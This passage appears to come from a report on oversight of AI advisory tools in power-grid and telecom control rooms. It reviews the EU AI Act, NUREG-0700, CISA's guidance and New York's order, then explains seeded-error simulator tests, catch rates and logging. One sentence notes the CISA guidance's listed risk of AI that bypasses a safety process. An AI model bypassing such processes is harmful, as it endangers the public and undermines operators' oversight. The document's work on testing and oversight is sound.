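The clause on automation bias addresses the right problem, but making operators aware of the bias is a weak remedy. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions do not prevent it. A developer might still add a warning to the manual and claim to have met the clause. A regulator could reply that Article 14 requires effective oversight, and that oversight is not effective if operators miss most errors. The Act does not settle this dispute because it sets no minimum share of errors that operators must catch.

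Other articles require the developer to state the system's accuracy in its instructions and to test the system against measures chosen in advance. The second icing experiment suggests that an average accuracy in the instructions may help an operator less than seeing the system's confidence in each case.

High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and the company using the system must keep those logs for at least six months. The logs would make errors easier to trace, and Wilden reported that tracing errors was a problem at most utilities. But the logs don't have to show what the operator checked before accepting or rejecting advice, so a company might not be able to calculate a catch rate from them.

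The company must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Enbridge spill suggests that their authority could matter as much as the display.

#### Is an advisory tool a "safety component"?

An AI tool for the electricity supply is high-risk only if it is a safety component. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on what this means. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists three conditions for critical infrastructure:

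1. The developer intends the tool to be used as a safety component.
2. The tool's purpose concerns running an electricity, gas, heating or water supply, road traffic, or critical digital infrastructure.
3. The government has designated the company using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

The same software can therefore be high-risk at one grid company and not at another. A company does not have to tell its supplier that it is a critical entity, so the supplier may not know which rules apply. The company can use the contract to require that the software meet the rules for high-risk systems.

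The first condition causes the most doubt. The draft guidelines classify a tool that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it monitors critical functions such as load distribution or grid stability. They exclude demand forecasting used to optimise the grid if other systems handle the core safety functions.

There are good arguments that advice can be covered. Article 14 mentions recommendations, so lawmakers evidently expected some high-risk systems to leave the decision to a person. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the draft guidelines, high-risk status depends on a system's intended purpose, and human involvement does not rule it out. Detecting a situation that may directly lead to physical harm also counts as a safety function, even if the tool takes no action.

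But the draft excludes tools that only support or inform people. One of its examples is a traffic system that provides insights without directly changing how traffic is managed. An AI tool that recommends starting a power station also changes nothing until an operator acts.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it has a safety function, meaning that it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It also qualifies if its failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. According to an introductory passage, a system intended solely for "user assistance" or "performance optimisation" has no safety function.

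The passage limits only the first case, so advice is not automatically exempt as user assistance. Advice intended to save money could still be covered if a failure of the tool endangered people.

In the three-line example, a tool that warns of an overload after the loss of line A or B monitors grid stability, so it looks much like the draft's high-risk example. A tool that recommends shutting down a city power station to save money looks like optimisation, which the draft excludes. The second tool may therefore face fewer duties, even though it is more dangerous because wrong advice to shut the station down could cause a blackout.

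A congestion tool such as TenneT's GridOptions could fit either description, since its switching plans relieve overloaded lines at low cost. A supplier could influence the tool's classification by describing it as preventing overloads or as reducing costs.

It is also unclear whether a blackout counts as harm. According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft covers systems that directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm or property damage. A blackout may leave the lines undamaged because protective relays disconnect them in time. But the European Commission says these systems are high-risk because their failure could endanger lives and disrupt society, and a blackout can do both.

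The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) won't settle whether a tool is high-risk. They state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission wrote them before the new definition became law. A company buying an AI tool for the control desk would be wise to require high-risk compliance in the contract, because the logs, tests and oversight measures would be useful even if a court later decided that the tool was exempt.

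#### When do the duties begin?

Before the 2026 amendments, most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as electricity supply and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The EU attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The amending regulation's introductory passages do not describe any change to Article 14.

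Many existing tools may be exempt from the duties for longer. The duties apply to a system already in use on 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a type and model of system, so one early installation can also exempt identical copies the supplier sells later.

For example, a congestion tool that a private grid company installs in November 2027 may never have to meet Article 14 if its design stays the same. If the supplier later replaces the language model inside the tool, someone will have to decide whether this is a significant change. Operators have a practical reason to treat it as one, since a new model may make different errors.

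Whether or not an advisory tool is high-risk, companies must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", which includes the skills to make informed decisions about using AI. The 2026 amendments weakened this duty by removing the requirement to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Under the new text, nobody has to guarantee a specific level for any individual. A control room could therefore comply by offering a course without testing whether operators had learned to catch errors.

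### Design rules for nuclear control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700) go into far more detail. The commission's staff use them to review the screens, alarms and controls of nuclear plants. The guidelines are not legally binding even for these plants, because a plant can propose another design and explain why it is acceptable.

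Under the guidelines, the screen should change visibly if a sensor or the display system fails, so that operators know the values are invalid. The flat lines on FirstEnergy's charts, described earlier, would not meet this guideline. A tool that supports decisions should show how certain its analysis is, give the reason for that estimate, and alert the operator when a problem is beyond its capability.

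NUREG-0700 also recommends checking measurements against each other using known physical relationships. In a reactor, coolant flow should be consistent with the power and the rise in temperature. The equivalent check on a power grid is to compare the power entering and leaving a connection point. Operators can use such checks to challenge an AI's advice without a second AI model.

A companion document, NUREG-0711, covers the design process, including validation in which crews operate the completed control room in a simulator. This can show whether a design that meets every guideline also works during an emergency.

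These guidelines would be a good starting point for a grid company, but they need adapting. A nuclear crew supervises one plant with a fixed layout, while a grid's layout changes every day and much of the evidence about it comes from other companies. The guidelines also predate language models that can give a fluent reason for a wrong answer. Asking a tool to explain its certainty is safer if the operator can check the explanation against the meters.

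### Security guidance and New York's inquiry

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computer systems, such as SCADA, that monitor and control physical equipment.

The guidance is voluntary. It advises companies to understand AI's risks, decide whether a particular use is justified, keep testing the models and maintain human oversight. The risks include AI models that drift as the real system changes, and AI that bypasses a safety process. A grid tool could drift after new solar parks or power lines change the flows it learned from.

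The guidance is more useful for deciding whether to connect an AI tool to the control system at all than for designing the tool's messages. A company could follow the recommendation to keep a person in charge and still give that person a single command with no meter readings beside it.

New York has started by requiring electric, gas and water utilities to report how they use AI. On 17 September 2026, the state's Public Service Commission gave them 60 days to list every use in their operations. Utility Dive reports that they must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the regulator will compare with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and state what kind of model each tool uses, such as classical machine learning or generative AI.

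The order defines AI to include systems that make predictions or recommendations, so it covers advisory tools, at least for reporting. In Europe, it is unclear whether such tools are covered. The regulator's concerns include invented answers, configuration errors and "functional brittleness", meaning that a tool may fail outside the conditions it was built for.

The inquiry could reveal how many control rooms receive AI advice, which is hard to establish from published sources, but it does not set a standard for displays or for tests with operators. If the regulator also asked how many wrong recommendations operators had caught, it could compare companies, but only if they counted them in the same way.

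### Telecom networks

Even fewer rules apply to advice from telecom tools. The European Commission's draft guidelines exclude AI used for trouble tickets, network optimisation and predicting network load. A tool that names the likely cause of an alarm flood is probably excluded, although a wrong diagnosis could delay the repair of a link that carries emergency calls.

Some telecom rules protect the data that an AI tool would need. After a storm disrupted 911 calls in several US states in 2012, the Federal Communications Commission adopted reliability rules for 911 providers in 2013, covering backup power, separate circuits and the links that carry monitoring data. If all the monitoring data for a region arrives over one link and that link fails during an emergency, neither the operators nor the AI tool can monitor the region. The tool might then treat the lack of alarms as a sign that the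 network is working.

Other rules require a particular result. The Australian regulator's court case against Optus depends on whether emergency calls got through, not on what the engineers' screens displayed. These rules give a company a strong reason to catch errors without prescribing how. But a regulator can enforce them only after a failure, and a company with a poor display may go years without a failure serious enough to reveal it.

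### Which problems do the rules address?

| Instrument | Binding? | Confidence | Dissent | Failure notices | Record-keeping | Testing with operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOP-010 and IRO-018 | Yes | Quality of data and analysis | No | Yes, for the alarm processor | Evidence of compliance | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 for electricity | Accuracy stated in the instructions | Power to override, but no second source | Operators must be able to notice malfunctions | Automatic logs | Tests of the system, but no catch rate |
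| NUREG-0700 | No | Yes, with the reason | Checks between related measurements | Yes | Alarm history | Through NUREG-0711 |
| CISA guidance | No | General advice | No | General advice on failing safely | General advice | Tests of the AI model |
| New York order | Yes | No | No | No | List of uses and policies | No |

The largest gap is that no binding instrument in the table requires a second source that could contradict the AI, although the earlier examples suggest that independent data are the best protection against a wrong line status. TOP-010 comes closest because it requires companies to judge the quality of analysis, which a company may choose to do by comparing results with live measurements.

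### Are general duties enough?

General duties have some advantages over detailed rules. A law that required a confidence percentage beside every recommendation would have made companies install a display that cannot reveal a wrong status for line C. Lawmakers also have little evidence from grid operators for choosing one display over another. One detailed rule wouldn't suit every control room either, because a company with three people on shift can't use the same procedures as PJM, and a tool for next-day planning needs a different display from one for emergencies.

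TOP-010 requires companies to tell operators when the alarm processor has failed, but lets each company choose the technology for doing so. A similarly general rule for AI could require companies to tell operators when a tool has stopped, how old its data are and which hours its analysis covers. Such a rule would still make sense if companies replaced today's models with a different kind of AI.

A company can meet a duty of human oversight on paper even if its operators miss most of the AI's errors. Suppose two companies use the same tool, which makes 20 errors a year. Both have trained operators, a button for rejecting advice, automatic logs and a warning about automation bias. Operators at the first company catch 80% of the errors and miss four a year. Operators at the second catch 10% and miss 18. An inspector who looked only at the documents and the screen would find no difference between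 the companies.

Requiring companies to measure and report how often their operators catch the AI's errors would reveal differences between displays without dictating which one to use. A company could choose to display commands, ranked options or evidence, but would have to show that its operators noticed errors with that design. The nuclear industry's simulator tests are a precedent for testing people and equipment together.

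A legal minimum catch rate would be harder to justify. Companies could reach it by testing with obvious errors, and a 90% catch rate for wrong meter readings would be little evidence of how well operators catch missing warnings. Comparing companies fairly would also require the same mix of errors and similar working conditions. For now, regulators could require each company to publish its test method and its results for each serious kind of error.

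## How can a control room find out whether its operators catch the AI's errors?

A control room can test whether its operators catch the AI's errors by giving them realistic work in a simulator, deliberately placing errors in the AI's advice and counting how many they notice in time. Two published evaluations of AI advice for grid control rooms measured trust, workload and ease of use, but neither deliberately placed errors in the advice.

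### Tests with grid operators so far

In 2025, Viebahn and colleagues evaluated GridOptions, the TenneT tool that offers operators several switching plans, with all eight of its users, who were all senior operators. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room, and nobody failed a task. Four operators needed no help, two asked a question only about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The average score was 90 out of 100. On a questionnaire about their confidence in AI tools and their willingness to use them daily, the operators averaged 69.

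Three of the eight operators then did larger tasks on their own, and they gave the tool 92 for usability and rated their workload at zero. The researchers had picked two of the three for their excellent results in the first round, so these ratings may not represent the other five. The evaluation included no case in which the AI gave poorer advice. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing whether the tool helps operators detect and deal with such cases.

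The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, tested a neural network that recommends remedies for problems found by contingency analysis. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) reports results from one pilot participant. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes him as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities. He worked through seven scenarios on a simulated grid, both with and without the AI.

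The AI identified equipment by number instead of by substation name, and it recommended cutting off customers too readily. The engineer managed without cutting off customers, often ignored the AI, and took longer with it in four of the seven scenarios. He could evidently reject advice he thought was bad. But the researchers did not plant any errors, and results from one person can't show how often other operators would catch them.

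The laboratory planned a larger study. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes its later work with operators from four utilities. That work concerned training and situation awareness rather than AI advice. In Europe, AI4REALNET, the research project behind AINETUS, sets out two validation campaigns in its *Evaluation and test protocols*. According to CORDIS, the project has defined 12 test scenarios and built software that simulates equipment failures and cyberattacks. Its progress report, which covers work up to September 2025, contains no results from operators.

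### Why trust and usability scores can't replace a catch rate

A trust score doesn't show whether an operator can tell good advice from bad. An operator who trusts the tool completely will accept its advice about line C when the record for that line is wrong, and one who distrusts it completely will reject that advice along with all the good advice.

Usability scores have a similar limitation, because a clear table is just as easy to read when it is based on the wrong line status. A low workload score could mean that the display makes checking easy or that operators have stopped checking.

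People's ratings of their own performance can also be wrong. The engineer at PNNL gave himself the highest possible rating in every scenario. In one scenario with the AI, he found a remedy that cleared every violation in the study simulator, but he left out one step when he applied it to the simulated live grid. He was confident the shorter version would work, and some violations still remained.

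The engineer's trust did not match the AI's usefulness either. In one scenario, he solved the problem with smaller changes to the grid when he had the AI, but he still trusted it less than the written procedures. He had already seen that scenario without the AI, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

Trust and usability scores can still help a company understand a poor catch rate. If operators miss errors because they can't match the AI's equipment numbers to substations, the company should fix the labels before it retrains anyone.

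### How to run a test with seeded errors

The company should start by replaying recorded days from its own grid in a simulator with the usual screens, alarms and phone calls. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) describes how TenneT's operators piece together information from many separate systems. A test that showed only the AI tool would remove both the distractions and the sources that could expose an error. Somebody also has to play the crew on line C and the reliability coordinator, so operators can make the calls they would make on a real shift.

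Testers then place errors among mostly sound advice. The table uses the example in which the operator has until 15:30 to start the city power station.

| Seeded error | What the tool does | What counts as catching it by 15:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | Recommends a distant power station | The operator finds that the overload risk would remain |
| Wrong diagnosis | Blames a faulty meter for rising flow | The operator establishes that the flow is real |
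| Missing warning | Gives no warning about the evening | The operator finds the overload risk independently |
| Stale data | Treats line C as in service | The operator establishes that C is out |
| False explanation | Recommends the city station because of low voltage | The operator gives the real reason, the possible loss of a line |

*Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that a classification of failures could help testers identify hazards, even if it doesn't show how to prevent them. The company should add its own tool's past mistakes to the classification.

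The test should include few errors, because operators who meet one every few minutes will start checking everything. But even one error in a session of ten recommendations is ten times the error rate of a tool that is right 99% of the time, and operators also know that someone is watching them. The test will therefore probably overestimate the share of errors they catch on an ordinary shift.

#### Why some operators should work without the AI

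If operators make a mistake after receiving wrong advice, the advice may have misled them, or the problem may have been hard. Testers can tell the difference only if other operators face the same problem without the AI.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes an experiment that compared people working with and without an automated aid. After hours of training and a test, 56 people diagnosed faults in a simulated spacecraft life-support system, 42 with an aid and 14 without. The aid gave one wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 people followed it. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. *AI Knows Best?* similarly found that, on questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more errors than people who didn't.

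The aid also helped on the other faults, where people with it were right nearly 100% of the time, compared with 91% for people without it. At these rates, the aid would reduce wrong diagnoses overall if it was wrong less than about 21% of the time, since 43% of 21% is 9%. This calculation ignores how serious each mistake is, and people would probably check more if the aid failed often.

A company with few operators can have each of them work on some scenarios with the AI and others without it. No operator should see the same scenario twice. The engineer at PNNL solved one repeated scenario from memory, so his time on it couldn't be used to assess the AI.

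#### What to ask and what to measure

Testers should ask both groups the same questions at the same moments, which the researchers in the formaldehyde plant study did not do. In PNNL's sessions with the four utilities, a trainer asked operators what had changed, what state the system was in and what would happen next, then scored their answers from 1 to 5. Fallon reports that these questions did not cover all of the operators' thinking, because the operators were already planning what to do. Testers should therefore also ask operators what they plan to do and why.

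The testers should ask a question such as "Which lines are in service?" only after the operator has accepted or rejected the advice, because it could give away the error about line C. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used this method in *Misuse of automation*. They stopped their simulation after people had made their decision, then asked them what they had checked and seen.

The main results should be:

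- the catch rate for each type of error
- the time operators took to catch each error, compared with the deadline
- the share of right advice that operators rejected
- the state of the simulated grid afterwards

Testers need to know when an operator catches an error, because one who notices at 15:40 that line C is out is too late to start the city station in time. They also need the share of right advice that operators reject, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error. *Engaging with AI* (2025) likewise measures how far people follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong. Testers also need the state of the grid, because an operator may catch an error and then choose a poor remedy.

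Software can also record which displays operators open. Fallon describes two measures that compare an operator's steps with the best sequence for the event. Content accuracy is

*TP* / (*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP* is the number of steps that appear in both sequences, *FP* the number of extra steps and *FN* the number of missing ones. Order accuracy is the longest run of shared steps in the right order (other steps may come between them), divided by the number of shared steps.

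Suppose the best sequence for checking line C is the flow meters, the outage log and then contingency analysis, but an operator opens the alarm list, contingency analysis and then the outage log. Two steps match, one is extra and one is missing, so content accuracy is 2/4. The two matching steps are in the wrong order, so order accuracy is 1/2. The scores help a trainer see that the operator never looked at the meters, but the extra check also lowers content accuracy, even though it may have been sensible.

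These records can't replace the catch rate, because people may open the right display and still miss the error. In the spacecraft experiment, 11 of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. They had spent less time on each reading than people who caught the error.

### How many trials are enough?

A test in which operators catch every error can still leave a lot of doubt. If they miss none in *n* independent trials, the highest miss rate *m* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is given by

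(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05

For large *n*, this is roughly 3/*n*.

| Trials with no missed errors | The true miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if each of GridOptions' eight users had caught one seeded error, their miss rate could therefore still have been 31%. Because those eight were the tool's only users, the uncertainty would mostly be about how well they would catch errors on other evenings.

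A small test is much better at exposing a bad display than at proving that a display is good. If six of eight operators missed an error, the true miss rate would very likely be above a third, and the company could start redesigning the display at once. Comparing two reasonable displays takes far more trials. A company would need about 80 with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 60% to 80%.

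#### Repeated trials on the same operators

Thirty trials with five operators give less information than 30 trials with 30 operators, because a careful operator tends to be careful every time. The earlier formula for independent votes in a panel of AI models also works for one operator's repeated trials. If the correlation between an operator's trials is 0.3, six trials by that operator count as only 2.4 independent ones, so 30 trials by five operators count as 12. Even if nobody missed an error in those 30 trials, the true miss rate could still be 22%.

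Operators also become more alert after the first error. In an experiment in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 80% of people whose aid had always been reliable missed the first fault it failed to report, but only 22% missed the next one. An operator's response to the first seeded error is therefore the best guide to how they would respond after weeks of good advice, and each operator can be tested this way only once.

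#### Pooling results across companies

Few control rooms have 30 operators who use the same tool, but several companies could run the same scenarios and combine their results. The work with four utilities shows that companies will at least send operators to joint training. A company without a suitable simulator could use a laboratory's. PNNL's *Human Factors Research for a Safer, More Reliable Grid* describes a simulated control room where researchers can replay scenarios and help evaluate AI tools.

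The companies should also report their results separately. Suppose operators at three companies each catch nine of ten errors, while those at a fourth catch three of ten. The pooled catch rate of 75% would hide the fourth company's problem, which may be a worse display, fewer staff or an outage log that is hard to reach.

### Does experiencing the AI's errors help operators catch them?

Operators who have seen the tool fail in training catch more errors, but the benefit seems limited to the kind of failure they saw. Bahner and colleagues trained 24 engineering students on a spacecraft simulation, with an aid that gave alarms and diagnosed faults. They warned all the students that the aid could fail, and for half of them it failed to report two of the ten faults during training.

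In the test that followed, 18% of the students who had experienced these failures missed the first unreported fault, compared with 80% of those who had only received the warning. The first group also checked more readings while the aid was silent. But 74% of all the students followed a wrong diagnosis at the end, with little difference between the two groups.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite kind of training. People who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't check more when the aid gave no warning. A grid company therefore needs to include both missing warnings and wrong advice in its training.

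Reichenbach and colleagues tested whether the benefit lasts. In their study, 88 engineering students used an aid that gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end. Half of the students had received a wrong diagnosis at the start as well. Of that half, 4.5% followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others. In the longer sessions, which lasted about two hours, students who had seen the early error checked more thoroughly throughout.

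Two hours and 20 correct diagnoses are very little compared with the weeks a grid operator may work without seeing an error. The participants were also students, and both experiments used versions of the same simulation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review, found that training could not prevent automation bias. These results don't contradict that finding, because some participants still followed wrong advice. But everyone had been warned, so the results show that experiencing a failure works much better than a warning alone.

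Training operators to open more displays may not be enough. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, five had opened every necessary reading, and four of those five seemed not to have fully taken in what they saw. Trainers could ask operators to predict a reading before opening it, so that a surprising value stands out, but these experiments did not test that method.

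Training with errors can also make people too suspicious. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes deliberately giving users faulty advice to see whether they reject it. It warns that some may rely on the AI too little as a result, and recommends a debriefing after each drill. A trainer could show the operator which check would have exposed the error, and how often the tool is right in normal use. If most operators miss the same error, the company should examine the display and the procedure before blaming the operators.

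Companies should keep these drills in the simulator. Wrong advice on a live desk could lead an operator to take a harmful action before anyone could intervene, and would distract the operator from the real grid.

### Can operators still do the work without the AI?

Operators need to be able to study the coming evening themselves so that they can challenge the AI and take over when it fails. The 56-person spacecraft experiment tested whether people lost such skills after using an aid for three 40-minute periods. In the last period, everyone had to work by hand again.

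People whose aid had only diagnosed faults or recommended actions became better at controlling the system by hand, as did people who had worked without an aid. People whose aid had also carried out the actions, and so had taken over this work, became slightly worse at it after only two hours. No group became worse at diagnosing faults.

If the same happens in a grid control room, operators who always receive a finished remedy may gradually lose the ability to work one out. The experiment can't show how quickly experienced operators would lose this ability over months or years.

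A company can find out by regularly timing each operator doing an evening study without the AI. If the study takes 50 minutes but the operator would typically have only 30 after the tool failed, the company must start the study earlier or have a second person help. Some exercises should also take away the contingency analysis program. In PNNL's hardest scenario, that program could not find a solution, so without the AI the engineer had to rely on written procedures and experience.

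None of these experiments shows how often operators should practise. A company could start with monthly exercises and hold them more often if operators become slower or make more mistakes.

### How to keep checking once the tool is in use

Before showing operators any advice, the company can run the tool in the background. The tool receives live data and records what it would have recommended, and engineers later compare this with what happened. The trial should be long enough to include storms, maintenance periods and different seasons. If the operator did something else, engineers have to simulate the tool's recommendation to find out whether it would have worked.

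This trial measures the tool's accuracy but not the catch rate, since no operator receives the advice. The mistakes the tool makes during the trial can also be used as realistic errors in the simulator.

#### What the log should contain

Picault and Goubet include traceability among the requirements for AI that runs grid studies. For each piece of advice, the log should contain:

- the data the tool read, and when each important item was last confirmed
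- the version of the model and its settings
- the advice, any stated confidence and exactly what the screen showed
- the displays the operator opened, the operator's decision and the reason
- what later turned out to be true

The company should also record when the tool completed a study and gave no warning. Without those entries, engineers can't tell whether the tool missed an overload or wasn't running.

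#### Reviewing accepted as well as rejected advice

If a company reviews only overrides, the cases in which an operator rejected the AI's advice, it will miss the wrong advice that operators accepted. Overrides show only the errors that operators caught and the good advice that they rejected by mistake.

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. Operators reject 12 of the wrong ones and 30 of the right ones. A review of all 42 rejections would find none of the eight errors that operators accepted. The 958 accepted recommendations include those eight, but a random sample of 100 would have about a 41% chance of containing none of them.

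A company could instead review every accepted recommendation that could have done serious harm, such as shutting down a power station. Software could also rerun each day's studies overnight, using line statuses that staff have since confirmed. If the corrected data would have changed the advice, an engineer should examine the case. The reruns would find errors caused by stale data, but they could miss errors in the tool's model of the grid.

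#### Retesting after an update

VSL, the Dutch measurement institute, is working with European partners to develop a test framework for grid data tools. Its research found that verifying software once, as is traditional, is not enough.

After each update to the AI, engineers can first run the old and new versions on the same recorded days, including all known errors, and examine every recommendation that differs. This takes no operator time. If the new version makes a different kind of serious error, presents its advice differently or is much more accurate, the company should repeat the seeded-error test with operators, using new scenarios because they will remember the old ones.
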